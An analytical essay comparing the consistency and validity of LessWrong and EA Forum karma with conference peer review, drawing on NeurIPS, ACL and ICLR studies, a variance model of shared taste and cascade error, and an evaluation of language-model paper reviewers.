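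That doesn't show that karma is a better predictor than peer review. NeurIPS reviewers scored the papers before anyone had cited the published versions, and most of those reviewers would never cite them. Karma and Review votes came from the same community, and people may have given some of the karma after the Review began.

### Two comparisons from the EA Forum

The EA Forum used a similar voting system for its Decade Review, in which members looked back over the forum's first ten years. About six months later, Nathan Young compared the results with karma scores in *Karma Police*. He took the top 150 posts in the Decade Review and the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the smaller audience of older posts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47.

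More than half of the posts on the Decade Review list were not among the 371. Young gave each of these a karma rank of 1,000, whatever its real position. He called his work mediocre, said it might contain errors, and invited readers to suggest better methods.

The rank of 1,000 given to posts that missed the list strongly affects the result. If half of the posts have that rank and the other half are spread evenly between 1 and 371, about 97% of the variance in karma ranks comes from whether a post made the list. The 0.47 therefore mostly measures whether posts nearer the top of the Decade Review were more likely to be among the 371. It contains very little information about how well karma orders the posts on the list.

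Young thought karma deserved a passing grade, but it's hard to be more precise because the Decade Review was also an incomplete record of value. Young noticed that it left out several influential books and podcasts, and suspected that voters had missed other good material because there was so much to read.

The other comparison used estimates of what posts had achieved. The researcher Nuño Sempere had estimated the value of early winners of the EA Forum Prize in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit meant to put different kinds of research on one scale. Another forum user compared these estimates with karma for eight of the posts and found a correlation of 0.4 (p = 0.3).

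Eight posts are too few to show much. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.42 to 0.86, and only a correlation above about 0.71 would have been statistically significant. All eight posts had won a prize, which again narrows the range, and the estimates of value were one person's judgment. But the estimates avoid one weakness of the Decade Review because they did not depend on how many members remembered a post.

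The fit implied that a particularly valuable research paper was worth 475 karma, but the user who made the comparison thought the right number was closer to 10,000, with huge variation. Even if karma puts posts in roughly the right order, a post with twice as much karma may be ten times as valuable or only slightly better.

Organisers can also accidentally make a later vote agree with karma. In *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated*, the EA Forum's team listed posts that readers had marked as "most valuable", but warned that relatively few people had taken part and that the page had shown readers the posts in order of karma.

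### Karma against links in 2022

The nearest equivalent to a citation on LessWrong is a pingback, a link from another page on the site. One of the site's developers counted pingbacks to find neglected posts for the Review and published the data in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. Nobody appears to have published a correlation between these counts and karma, so the figures below are a new calculation.

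The raw link counts can be misleading because they include authors' links to their own posts. "Notes on Resolve" has only 9 karma but 28 links, all from its own author. Excluding self-links, 64 posts from 2022 have at least 12 links, and most of them are about alignment. Among these 64, the correlation between karma and links is 0.58 on logarithmic scales, with a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.72. Without the five posts that have 73 or more links, the correlation falls to 0.44.

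Individual posts show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Post | Karma | Links from other authors |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | 870 | 157 |
| "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | 862 | 28 |
| "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" | 647 | 17 |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | 273 | 90 |
| "How likely is deceptive alignment?" | 101 | 35 |

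"How likely is deceptive alignment?" has twice as many links from other authors as "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", but less than a sixth of the karma, so someone who sorted posts by karma could easily have missed it.

The correlation of 0.58 probably overstates how well karma predicts usefulness. More writers see a popular post and may link to it, and each link brings readers who may upvote it. The karma was also recorded at the time of the count, a year or more after most posts appeared, so we can't tell from it what early scores would have predicted. Some writers link to posts they are criticising, so not every link is a sign of usefulness. But leaving out posts with few links narrows the range and probably lowers the correlation.

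RobertM's *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase* (2023) offers another rough comparison, listing the leading posts by nomination vote. The first seven had 870, 334, 612, 862, 341, 298 and 350 karma, in that order. All seven were popular, and the one with the most karma came first. But the post with 334 karma ranked above those with 612 and 862, and a post in the table with 647 ranked below eighth. These were nomination votes, cast before most reviewers had written anything, so the final order may have been different.

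### Do Alignment Forum members choose the same posts?

Another way to test a verdict is to ask a different group of judges. In some Reviews, the LessWrong team has counted Alignment Forum members' votes separately, which shows whether specialists and the broader community value the same work.

In the 2018 Review, 20 of the 75 posts were about AI. "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?", a technical post about whether the simplest program for a task could contain a harmful subprocess, did not make the overall top 15, but Alignment Forum members ranked it in their top ten of all posts. Specialists may be better placed to see the value of such a post.

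The 2020 Review had 211 voters and 121 posts in the final. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* compares three electorates: all voters, those with at least 1,000 karma, and Alignment Forum members. Nearly the same posts made all three top tens, in different orders. The clearest disagreement was over first place, which all voters together gave by a landslide to microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid from everyday activities. Voters with at least 1,000 karma and Alignment Forum members both chose "Draft report on AI timelines", Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, and the Alignment Forum members chose it by a wide margin.

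The top tens are nearly identical, whereas the two sets of committees at NeurIPS 2021 shared only three of their top picks. Some of this difference is expected because both of the smaller electorates were part of the larger one, so their votes count on both sides of the comparison. The NeurIPS committees had no members in common.

The 2019 Review shows how much agreement overlap alone can create. Of its 88 voters, 61 had at least 1,000 karma. Even if every ballot were unrelated random noise of the same size, the totals from those 61 would correlate at √(61/88), or about 0.83, with the totals from all 88. With so much overlap, it is unsurprising that the organisers saw no major differences that year between the two electorates' top ten posts, or between their top forty or fifty.

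A fairer test would compare Alignment Forum members' votes with everyone else's, so that nobody's vote counted twice. Even then, both groups would have chosen from the same finalists, could have read the same reviews, and would have known roughly how popular each post was.

The split over first place in 2020 is stronger evidence than the agreement, because overlap makes two totals more alike, so it can't explain a disagreement by itself. The leads were also large, so the split probably isn't just noise. Voters were supposed to reward significant intellectual contributions, and some members questioned whether a practical tool like microCOVID qualified. A reader who had used it throughout the pandemic and a researcher planning around AI timelines could both have voted carefully and put different posts first.

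## How do the errors of the two systems differ in kind?

A fresh sample of LessWrong members would probably have put microCOVID first again in the 2020 Review, and a fresh sample of Alignment Forum members would probably have chosen the report on AI timelines again. If either group was wrong about which post was more valuable, repeating its vote wouldn't have corrected the mistake. A lucky early vote can also keep a mediocre post on the home page, but a second run would probably not repeat that error.

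### A score in four parts

A simple model separates these errors. Suppose n judges score a text and the filter takes their average:

score = q + t + c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Here q is the text's merit. Shared taste, t, is how far the whole pool of judges over- or underrates such a text for reasons unrelated to merit. Cascade error, c, is what the judges in one run pick up from each other, and e₁ to eₙ are their individual errors. If these parts are independent, with variances Q, T, C and E, the variance of the average score is

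V = Q + T + C + E/n

In a rerun, q and t stay the same while c and the individual errors change. The correlation between two runs (consistency) and the correlation between one run and merit (validity) are therefore

consistency = (Q + T) / V

validity = √(Q / V)

When judges share more of the same taste, two runs agree more with each other but reflect merit less accurately. Adding judges reduces only E/n, the error that averages out across judges. Without cascade error, the consistency formula is the same as the Spearman–Brown formula.

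The table applies these formulas to invented numbers.

| | Q | T | C | E | n | Consistency | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Forum | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 6 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Forum with stronger cascades | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Each forum voter is less careful than a reviewer, but with sixty voters, most of their errors cancel out. Two runs of the forum agree with each other much more than two committees do, but the forum is slightly worse at identifying merit. With stronger cascades, it does worse at both agreement and identifying merit.

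Adding judges helps the committee much more than the forum. Going from four reviewers to eight raises the committee's consistency to 0.73 and its validity to 0.78. Going from 60 voters to 600 raises the forum's consistency only to 0.87 and its validity only to 0.66, because individual error was already a small part of the total.

The committee's consistency of 0.57 is close to what NeurIPS measured in 2021, but the split between merit and taste is a guess. A committee with Q = 0.6 and T = 0.6 would be equally consistent but have a validity of only 0.53, and a NeurIPS-style experiment couldn't distinguish it from the committee in the table.

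The forum's numbers rest on even less evidence. They show that a filter can be more consistent but less accurate than another, but they don't establish that this is true of LessWrong. If the forum's T were below 0.7 instead of 1, its judgments would also be more valid than the committee's.

Karma is a total, so the model also covers differences in audience size. Luck in attracting early readers belongs in C because it would vary between reruns, while a well-known author's larger audience belongs in T because it would be there in every rerun.

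### Language models that agree with themselves

Researchers at Meta have built a reviewing system that is probably very consistent but not equally valid. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiment with language models as judges. A model reviewed papers from recent conferences against a long list of criteria, then made up to 20,000 pairwise comparisons between them. A rating system like the one used in chess turned the results into a ranking, and the top quarter counted as accepted. Zhao and colleagues ran each of four models twice and counted how many decisions changed.

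Repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other more often than the human committees at NeurIPS had. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models give a "more reliable and less random signal of paper quality". The test supports "less random", but it doesn't show that the signal is about quality. Two runs of one model share all its preferences, which increase agreement whether or not they track quality.

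Comparisons between models support this reading. OpenAI's o1 and o3 mostly agreed, as did two of Google's Gemini models, but some pairs from different companies disagreed more than two random committees would. If two rankings are unrelated, the squares of their correlations with merit can add to at most 1, so the correlations can't both be above 0.71. At least one of these self-consistent models must therefore have been a fairly imperfect judge.

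Zhao and colleagues also have some separate evidence of validity. Higher-rated papers were more likely to have been accepted by the real conferences, and the criteria predicted citations better than human reviewers' scores did. But an automated search had chosen the criteria because they predicted citations, and some of the papers may have been in the models' training data.

The citation errors also look too large. Guessing the average for every paper was reportedly off by 5.3 citations on average, although papers in the dataset had a mean of only 2.07. The average error should be at most about 4.1, unless the test papers were cited unusually often.

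### When is it better for errors to vary?

Cortes and Lawrence warn against making consistency a goal in itself. Two committees that accepted papers for having a lot of references would agree and both be wrong. Any process will make mistakes, and they argue that it may be better if those mistakes vary, because otherwise one type of paper could be wrongly rejected every time.

We can use the four-part model to test this argument by comparing two filters with the same validity, 0.69. One is the committee from the example, whose errors are mostly individual. The other has no individual or cascade error but much more shared taste (T = 1.1), so its consistency is 1. Each accepts the top quarter of submissions, and authors can resubmit rejected papers unchanged to new judges from the same pool. A "strong" paper here is 1.5 standard deviations above average in merit, or at about the top 7%.

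| Chance of acceptance | Strong paper, first try | Strong paper, within three tries | Average paper, first try | Average paper, within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly vary | 69% | 95% | 18% | 41% |
| Errors always recur | 69% | 69% | 18% | 18% |

Nearly every strong paper eventually gets in if the errors vary, but if they recur, nearly a third never do, however often their authors try. So Cortes and Lawrence are right that inconsistency can protect good work, but it also lets in more than twice as many average papers by the third try. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose a strong paper than to publish an average one. It could easily be worthwhile in a young field that may have overlooked important ideas.

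Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, at least 246 later appeared at nine venues that Cortes and Lawrence consider top-tier. AAAI published 72 of them, and its submission deadline was six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. NeurIPS published 15 in later years. A rejection therefore often wasn't final, but this doesn't prove that the original rejections were mistakes, since researchers may have improved their papers and other venues have different standards.

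However, second chances take time, and early-career researchers may not have much. Cortes and Lawrence point out that counting papers at leading conferences is an especially unreliable way to judge these researchers, because they have had fewer attempts for good and bad luck to even out.

A forum post usually has only one chance to find readers. One commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* complained that people read posts only within a few days of publication, or perhaps a few weeks, unless the posts are curated or hugely upvoted. But academic papers keep gaining readers as their citations accumulate. The commenter proposed ranking posts by how many links they had attracted in recent months, which would give an overlooked post another way onto the front page.

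Posts already get some second chances. An author can rewrite an idea under a new title, another writer can link to the original, and members reassess older posts in the LessWrong Review. But members nominate only a small share of posts for the Review, and they can only nominate posts they remember.

The argument for varying errors still partly applies to forums, because Cortes and Lawrence are concerned with types of work as well as single papers. If a promising research direction produces ten posts and five get low karma through bad luck, their writers may feel unfairly treated, but readers can still discover the direction through the other five. A shared dislike of the whole direction, however, would count against all ten.

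In the example, a forum post as strong as the one in the table has a 19% chance of reaching the top quarter if it is one standard deviation below average on shared taste. A post of average strength has a 47% chance if it is one standard deviation above average on taste. The forum therefore favours the weaker post, even though it is a more consistent filter than peer review.

### Reviewers conform too

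Real committees have some cascade error, because reviewers can change their scores after reading one another's reports. The example leaves this out, so it understates the committee's error.

Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, studied how reviewers changed their scores at ACL 2018, a leading conference on language processing. Of 3,870 scores, 245 rose and 248 fell after the authors had replied and the reviewers had seen each other's reports. The best predictor of a change, by far, was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the others. Reviewers who changed their scores tended to move them toward that average.

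The text of the authors' replies added little to the model's accuracy. With only the reviewers' scores, the model reached an F1 score of 0.526, a measure of predictive accuracy that here weighted rises, falls and unchanged scores equally. Adding features of the replies, such as how specific and convincing they were, raised it to 0.540. The replies mattered somewhat more for borderline papers.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as conformity bias, but a reviewer who moves towards the others may also have learned something. If two colleagues point out a missing control experiment, lowering a high score is the right response. The ACL data can't distinguish learning from conformity, because both bring scores closer together. However, agreement between separate committees barely changed at NeurIPS 2021, which suggests that learning isn't the main cause.

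Conferences also differ in how scores change during review. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of ICLR papers before the authors replied with their final scores. In 2025, 23% of scores rose and only about 1% fell. If reviewers were only conforming to one another, high scores should fall about as often as low ones rise, as happened at ACL. The imbalance at ICLR suggests that authors persuaded many reviewers, or wore them down.

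Reviewers' scores at ICLR still ended up closer together. Kargaran and colleagues measured disagreement as the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper. In 2025, that gap fell from about 1.46 points to 1.33 on a ten-point scale. The table shows how much it shrank for different outcomes.

| Final outcome | Fall in disagreement, 2024 | Fall in disagreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oral | 41% | 48% |
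| Spotlight | 29% | 26% |
| Poster | 17% | 16% |
| Rejected | 7% | 6% |
| Withdrawn | 2% | 1% |
| All papers | 10% | 9% |

Kargaran and colleagues suggest that reviewers influence each other most on high-quality papers, but selection could produce the same pattern. A paper is much more likely to become an oral if its sceptical reviewers raise their scores, so orals are partly papers whose reviewers happened to converge. The 9% to 10% figure for all papers is a better guide to how much reviewers influence each other. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that even this figure doesn't isolate conformity, because they had no control group of reviewers who read the authors' reply without seeing the other reviews.

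They also report that many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, before most authors could have written a careful reply. This suggests that the other reviews alone had an effect, but the timing may be partly an artefact because the reviewing system at first stamped every review with its release time.

Huang found another sign of convergence in the ICLR data. Unanimous scores were more common in 2020 and 2021 than predicted by Huang's model, which treats reviewers as independent. In 2020, 23.7% of papers received unanimous scores, compared with the 19.2% the model predicted. Differences between reviewers that the model leaves out could also have contributed to the gap.

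Reviewers don't seem to simply follow whoever speaks first. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), Stelmakh and colleagues randomly assigned papers to different ways of opening the discussion. According to Huang's summary, they found no evidence that the reviewer who opened it had an outsized influence. Gao and colleagues also found no sign that more confident reviewers pulled the others towards them. So reviewers probably adjust to each other, whereas on a voting site the earliest voters can influence everyone who comes later.

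In the trial, reviewers who joined the discussion had also given lower scores, on average, than reviewers as a whole. If critical reviewers generally speak up more, papers with an obvious weakness may suffer in every committee's discussion. That would be closer to shared taste than to cascade error, and rerunning the review would not reveal it.

Independent first reports also limit how far a committee can drift from its initial judgments. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an estimate that score changes at ACL 2018 probably affected the acceptance of only 6.6% of papers. At ICLR 2025, about three-quarters of scores stayed the same. LessWrong voters never record a judgment before they see the score, so nobody can count how many would have voted differently without it.

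Cascade error could still be substantial in committees, so we can't treat it as a problem only for forums. If opinions shared within a committee explain the whole mismatch in the 2014 NeurIPS figures, C would be about 0.44 on the scale of the example, more than the 0.3 assumed for the forum. That is probably an upper estimate, given the early date of the calibration.

### Tastes that reviewers share

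Politeness is a small example of shared taste in peer review. In the ACL data, authors whose replies contained no very polite sentences were somewhat more likely to have a score lowered. Gao and colleagues call this a weakness of the process, since politeness has nothing to do with a paper's quality. For borderline papers, polite replies seemed to protect against a lower score but not to earn a higher one.

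They also found phrases that were more common in accepted papers than in rejected ones, including signs of mathematics, a test of statistical significance, an appendix, figures with several parts and citations of fashionable recent work. Some of these features probably go with careful research. But if reviewers like the look of a paper with equations and an appendix, separate committees will agree about it whether or not the equations are useful.

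Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to sort the strengths and weaknesses in ICLR reviews into categories. Complaints about novelty mattered most for predicting a reviewer's score, followed by complaints about experiments, such as weak baselines or too few datasets. Novelty and thorough experiments are reasonable standards for most machine learning papers, but they could be a poor fit for a conceptual alignment paper that clarifies an old problem and has no experiments to run. Each new committee might raise the same objections to such a paper, so resubmitting it would help much less than the table above suggests.

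### What alignment researchers think each filter misses

Rohin Shah began the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts* by saying he thought a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them. He wrote that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely to him at the time.

Another participant replied that reviewers need only make "different mistakes, not fewer mistakes". Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, though he still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. In the model's terms, the reply holds for individual errors but not for shared taste. A reviewer who is no better than the author can still notice a gap the author overlooked, unless both learned to overlook it from the same community.

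Peer review and forum discussion may miss flaws in different ways if forum discussion neglects the details of research, as participants believed. One NeurIPS committee sometimes overlooked a mistake that the other found, so a rerun of the review would have caught it. If hardly any forum readers check a proof, the same mistake could survive several reruns of the discussion.

Some of that checking happens in private, however. One researcher in the discussion said he gave feedback on papers directly to their authors, and that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. Another participant said some posts get a detailed review in a private document before publication. A post without critical comments may therefore have been examined closely, but other readers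 can't see what the private reviewers found.

Several people worried that forums reward agreement. The commenter who complained about short attention spans thought the Alignment Forum reinforced an echo chamber that already existed on LessWrong. He also claimed, without offering data, that people usually upvote a post before reading past the title. He admitted that the forum's failure to promote some of his own posts had shaped his view.

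Some evidence suggests that voters don't simply reward agreement. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" disagrees with LessWrong's founder on many points and has almost as much karma as his own "AGI Ruin". But prominent members of the community wrote both posts, on a question it already cared about, so they can't show how voters treat an unfamiliar approach from an outsider, which is where a shared taste would do the most damage.

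Alignment researchers also differ in taste. One participant thought you were unlikely to find uncontroversial work unless you looked within a particular camp, such as the researchers working on AI debate. Members of different camps often accept a paper's technical claims but disagree about whether it makes progress on alignment.

The effect of such a division on karma depends on who votes. If one camp always dominates, its preferences are part of the forum's shared taste. If the mix of voters changes from day to day, the same preferences add noise, because a post's score depends on which camp is online.

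Academic reviewers are less likely to belong to any of these camps, but they may not know the subject. One researcher considering starting an alignment journal wrote that existing venues have few reviewers who are experts in the field, so their reviews are often poor and focus on distractions. Other problems he listed were slow decisions, with four months considered good, and authors who never learned to write the kind of paper machine learning conferences accept.

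The same researcher argued that feedback from like-minded colleagues is not enough. Criticism from people who think differently is unpleasant and takes effort to use, so he expected authors to seek too little of it. He was particularly concerned about groups that feel good about their own work and don't engage with other researchers' objections.

Another participant was unsure how much outsiders could contribute. A theorist might not be very good at criticising an interpretability paper in detail, but might notice a mistake that specialists miss because they are used to seeing it.

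## Is karma noisier than peer review?

Nobody has measured how well two independent runs of karma would agree. The closest published figures are correlations between karma and a later vote. The correlation between the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 was 0.55. On a common scale, the karma correlations are lower, but this comparison can't settle whether karma is noisier than peer review. Unless a source is named, the conversions, bounds and hypothetical cases below are new calculations from published figures.

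### From a correlation to a shared top quarter

Suppose two scores each follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r, and each list consists of the top quarter. The cutoff is then 0.674 standard deviations above average. An item with a first score of x has an expected second score of rx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Averaging its chance of passing the second cutoff over all items that passed the first gives

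overlap = 4 × ∫ φ(x) Φ((rx − 0.674) / √(1 − r²)) dx, for x from 0.674 upwards

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a paper in the middle of the first committee's top quarter scores about 1.15. If r is 0.55, its expected score from the second committee is 0.63, just short of the cutoff, so it gets in again slightly less than half the time.

| Comparison | r | Share of one top quarter that is also in the other | Share of one bottom quarter that is in the other's top quarter | Random pairs in the same order |
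|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 0.55 | 51% | 6% | 69% |
| Karma and the 2018 Review | 0.355 | 41% | 12% | 62% |
| The same, without "Affordance Widths" | 0.425 | 44% | 10% | 64% |
| EA Forum karma and the Decade Review | 0.47 | 46.5% | 8% | 66% |
| No relation | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The conversion works well for NeurIPS. In 2014, each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers and they had 22 in common, also about 51%. For 2021, the final scores' correlation of 0.586 converts to an expected overlap of 53%, and the actual overlap was 49%. That gap could be due to chance or to area chairs who departed from the scores.

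Cortes and Lawrence simulated the same thing with 100,000 samples but expected an overlap of 61% to 63%. They used the variances from their calibration model, which imply more agreement between committees than there was in the experiment. They suspected their estimate was optimistic, because the simulation left out the discussions that lead to a real decision.

### Why 44% against 51% doesn't show that karma is noisier

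The two NeurIPS committees followed the same instructions at the same time, but karma and the Review measure different things at least a year apart. They could therefore disagree even if each were perfectly repeatable, for example if karma reflected what readers enjoyed that week and the Review reflected what they were still using a year later.

The posts in the comparison were also a select group. LessWrong had 1,703 posts in the first Review's year, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, and only 75 of them (4%) reached the final vote. NeurIPS drew its duplicated papers at random from all submissions. If the 2014 chairs had compared the committees' scores only for papers that the first committee accepted, the correlation would have dropped from 0.55 to about 0.31, based on the range-restriction formula used earlier for citations, which is lower than any karma figure in the table.

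This doesn't show that karma is better than peer review either. Members did not choose the finalists by karma alone, so we don't know the right correction for karma. The EA Forum's 0.47 largely reflects the arbitrary rank given to posts missing from the karma list, so its 46.5% is the least trustworthy entry.

The karma correlations do put a floor under karma's consistency, if the errors in karma are independent of the errors in the later vote. Let k be the consistency of karma and v the consistency of the later vote. Let t be the correlation that the two would have if endless reruns averaged away all their noise. Then

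r = t√(kv), so k = r² / (t²v)

Neither t nor v can be more than 1, so k must be at least r². The three karma correlations give minimum values for k of 0.13, 0.18 and 0.22.

Those floors are very low, and karma's consistency would be that low only if the later vote were perfectly repeatable and measured exactly the same thing as karma. Suppose the correlation is 0.425 and the Review's consistency, v, is 0.7. If t is 0.9, karma's consistency is 0.32, well below that of NeurIPS. If t is 0.7, it is 0.53, about the same. If t is 0.6, it is 0.72, well above. Nobody has measured t or v, so a correlation of 0.425 is compatible with all three results.

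Even the floor of 0.18 is uncertain. With only 75 posts, the true correlation could be as low as 0.22, which would lower the floor to 0.05. The two sets of voters also overlap, which weakens the floor further. If quirks that the same people repeated in both votes contributed 0.1 of the 0.425 correlation, the remaining 0.325 would give a floor of 0.11.

### How many voters, and how much cascade error?

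The four-part model can show what would have to be true for karma to be more repeatable than a committee. Merit and shared taste both return in a rerun, so only their combined variance matters for consistency, and it can be set to 1. On that scale, an individual reviewer's error had a variance of 2.45 in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation. Forum voters have no duty to read closely, so suppose that their error is twice as large, at 4.9. With n equally weighted voters and cascade error C, karma's consistency is

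1 / (1 + C + 4.9/n)

| Equivalent number of equally weighted voters | C = 0 | C = 0.25 | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C at which karma only equals NeurIPS (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.31 | Always below |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Without cascade error, karma becomes more consistent than the committee at about six voters. If cascade error is as large as the lasting differences between posts (C = 1), no number of voters is enough, because karma's consistency cannot exceed 0.5.

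The result depends on how careless voters are. If their error had four times the variance of a reviewer's instead of twice, karma would need twelve voters to overtake the committee even without cascades, and the tipping point for twenty voters would fall from 0.57 to 0.33. The table also assumes that posts differ about as much as conference submissions do. LessWrong has no submission standard comparable to a conference's, so its posts may vary more, which would make karma look more repeatable even if its voters were no better.

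The argument that karma is less noisy holds only if a post gets at least a dozen or so effective voters and cascade error stays below roughly 0.5. Both conditions seem plausible for a widely read post, but much less so for a post with 20 karma, because a single strong vote can reduce eleven voters to fewer than four effective ones.

The main unknown is still the size of cascade error. Karma becomes noisier than NeurIPS when cascade error exceeds about 32% of the variance in karma for a post with 20 voters, or 41% for a post with 60. Based on the earlier estimate from gwern's posts, a lucky break that doubles the karma of half of all posts would account for about a quarter of the variance, and two independent breaks of that size would account for about 39%. So one such break per post wouldn't make karma noisier than NeurIPS for posts with 20 or more voters, but two might. A strong early upvote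 and a mention in a popular newsletter could be enough, though no one knows how often a post gets both.

Nobody assigns readers to forum posts, and the argument that karma is noisier usually starts there. This self-selection adds noise only if a rerun would attract a different mix of readers, and the same condition applies to the rival camps of alignment researchers.

*Improving on the Karma System*, a LessWrong post that proposes replacing karma with star ratings, lists several complaints of this kind, only some of which are about noise. Bandwagoning causes cascade error, and a sudden influx of readers is also noise if it could as easily have happened on another day. Another complaint is that skimmers cast far more votes than careful readers. If a site has equal numbers of each, and skimmers vote on thirty posts a week while careful readers vote on three, skimmers cast 91% of the votes.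 They would do so in every rerun, so the imbalance harms validity but leaves consistency intact or even improves it.

Another complaint in the post is that karma doesn't distinguish a divisive post from one that left readers indifferent. If all votes have equal weight, a post with thirty upvotes and thirty downvotes has about the same karma as one that nobody voted on. The divisive post's score is less repeatable, because it depends on which side happens to vote more.

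### People who have compared the two directly

No published study appears to have put the same work through both systems. The people who have compared them have mostly relied on argument.

One LessWrong writer argued that forums do better because every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in their field, and only one of them needs to notice something promising and draw others to it. This is a good argument about the risk of overlooking good work. If each of twenty specialists has a 10% chance of reading a strong post and recognising its value, the chance that at least one does is 88%. With five specialists, the chance falls to 41%, so the argument depends heavily on how many people are looking.

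The rule also helps weaker posts. If each of the twenty specialists has a 3% chance of being wrongly impressed by a mediocre post, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will be. A committee that requires several reviewers to agree will miss more good work but accept less bad work.

The same writer thought that public discussion discourages careless criticism because careless critics damage their reputations. That may be true of comments, but readers can't see who cast a vote, so the argument gives no reason to trust karma.

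An academic who had given up on sorting through forum posts replied that finding the good ones takes a lot of effort. The writer suggested reading only posts that already had many upvotes or praise from trusted people. This is sensible advice for a busy reader, but if all the specialists follow it, none of them will read the posts that get little early support, and the argument that one specialist is enough will fail.

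An AI safety researcher argued on the EA Forum that forum upvotes are no substitute for peer review. He wrote that peer review is the best institution anyone has invented for finding the truth together, because nearly every academic discipline has adopted it. He added that forum commenters are often not experts and can't block publication, so authors take their objections less seriously.

The wide adoption of peer review is some evidence that it is useful, but little evidence about how noisy it is. NeurIPS used peer review too, and found that half of its acceptances would change if the review were repeated. The researcher's own example was a theorem he had published at a leading AI theory conference. It implied that a certain kind of agent could reach human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone, yet his Alignment Forum post about it had only 22 upvotes and one comment. The example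 shows that the two filters can disagree, but not which was right. The most upvoted reply to his essay also disputed part of his account.

He also cited evidence that averaging more people's estimates gives a more accurate result. On its own, that evidence favours karma, which usually has many more judges than peer review. He could answer that forum voters aren't trying hard enough or aren't independent, and the table above depends on the assumption of independence.

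In *Improving Karma*, which also contains the Decade Review comparison, Nathan Young rated the EA Forum's ranking between 0.4 and 0.95 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. NeurIPS scored about 0.35 on a similar scale, where 0 is a lottery, but that score measures how well two noisy committees agreed with each other. A single committee should agree better with the truth. With a correlation of 0.55 between committees, one committee's top quarter could share up to 63% of its papers with the true top quarter, which would score 0.51. Most of Young's range is above that, but the range was a guess he used in a cost estimate, so it isn't evidence that karma does better.

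Young thinks karma fails because members give the most upvotes to posts that a typical member can understand and check, such as posts about the community, and fewer to specific, valuable criticism that is hard to verify. If he is right, the same specialised posts would get fewer upvotes each time. He also considers the reply that karma is only meant to guide people to posts they will enjoy, in which case it may be right to favour accessible posts.

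*Paper Espresso* (2026), which describes a service that has tracked AI papers since May 2023, makes a different argument for upvotes. The median paper has 13 upvotes, a paper at the 90th percentile has 52, and the most popular has 664. *Paper Espresso* takes this long tail as proof that upvotes have "genuine discriminative power" and justify ranking papers by them.

The inference doesn't hold, because luck can also create a long tail. Two lucky doublings would take a paper from 13 upvotes to 52 whatever its merits. In the Music Lab experiments, letting people see earlier choices made success both more unequal and less predictable. An uneven distribution shows that upvotes separate papers, but finding out whether the same papers would end up on top again would require rerunning the voting.

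### Rejecting weak work

Conference review has better evidence behind it as a way to discard the weakest work. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.55, only about 6% of the papers in one committee's bottom quarter would be in the other's top quarter. Each NeurIPS committee accepted less than a fifth of the papers the other rejected, and among rejected papers, scores were somewhat related to later citations.

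No comparable evidence exists for karma, because the Review's final vote includes only posts that somebody nominated. A low score may just mean that few people read the post. Posts with few voters belong in the top rows of the table, where karma is less repeatable than NeurIPS even with little or no cascade error. A score far below zero from many voters is more informative than a low positive one, since those voters must at least have opened the voting controls.

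This advantage applies only to work that conference reviewers know how to judge. One alignment researcher described peer review as a basic check that work is new, clearly communicated and above some minimum standard, but only in areas reviewers already care about. A conceptual essay could fail that check because it is the wrong kind of text.

### Ordering the middle

Neither system orders middling work well. Two committees would put a random pair of submissions in the same order about 69% of the time, and less often if the papers were close in quality. For a post with the equivalent of 60 voters, the table implies 77% if cascade error is 0.25 and 66% if it is 1. Nobody has measured cascade error, so karma could be better or worse than the committees.

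Noise in karma probably affects good posts with modest audiences most. One EA Forum member suspected that posts with low or medium karma, approved by a small audience that read them carefully, may often have more impact than popular ones. The table gives some support to part of this, because such scores would be noisy and the group should therefore contain more misplaced posts than the top of the ranking does. But the positive correlations between karma and later votes suggest that these posts aren't better on average.

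### Picking the few best

NeurIPS committees were inconsistent in choosing the best papers. In 2021, their choices for orals and spotlights had only three papers in common. If they had each taken the top 3.1% by final score, the correlation of 0.586 would predict about seven. If seven is the right expectation, the chance of three or fewer is roughly 7%, so the low overlap could be bad luck. It could also reflect the extra subjectivity that Beygelzimer and colleagues suspected in choosing highlights.

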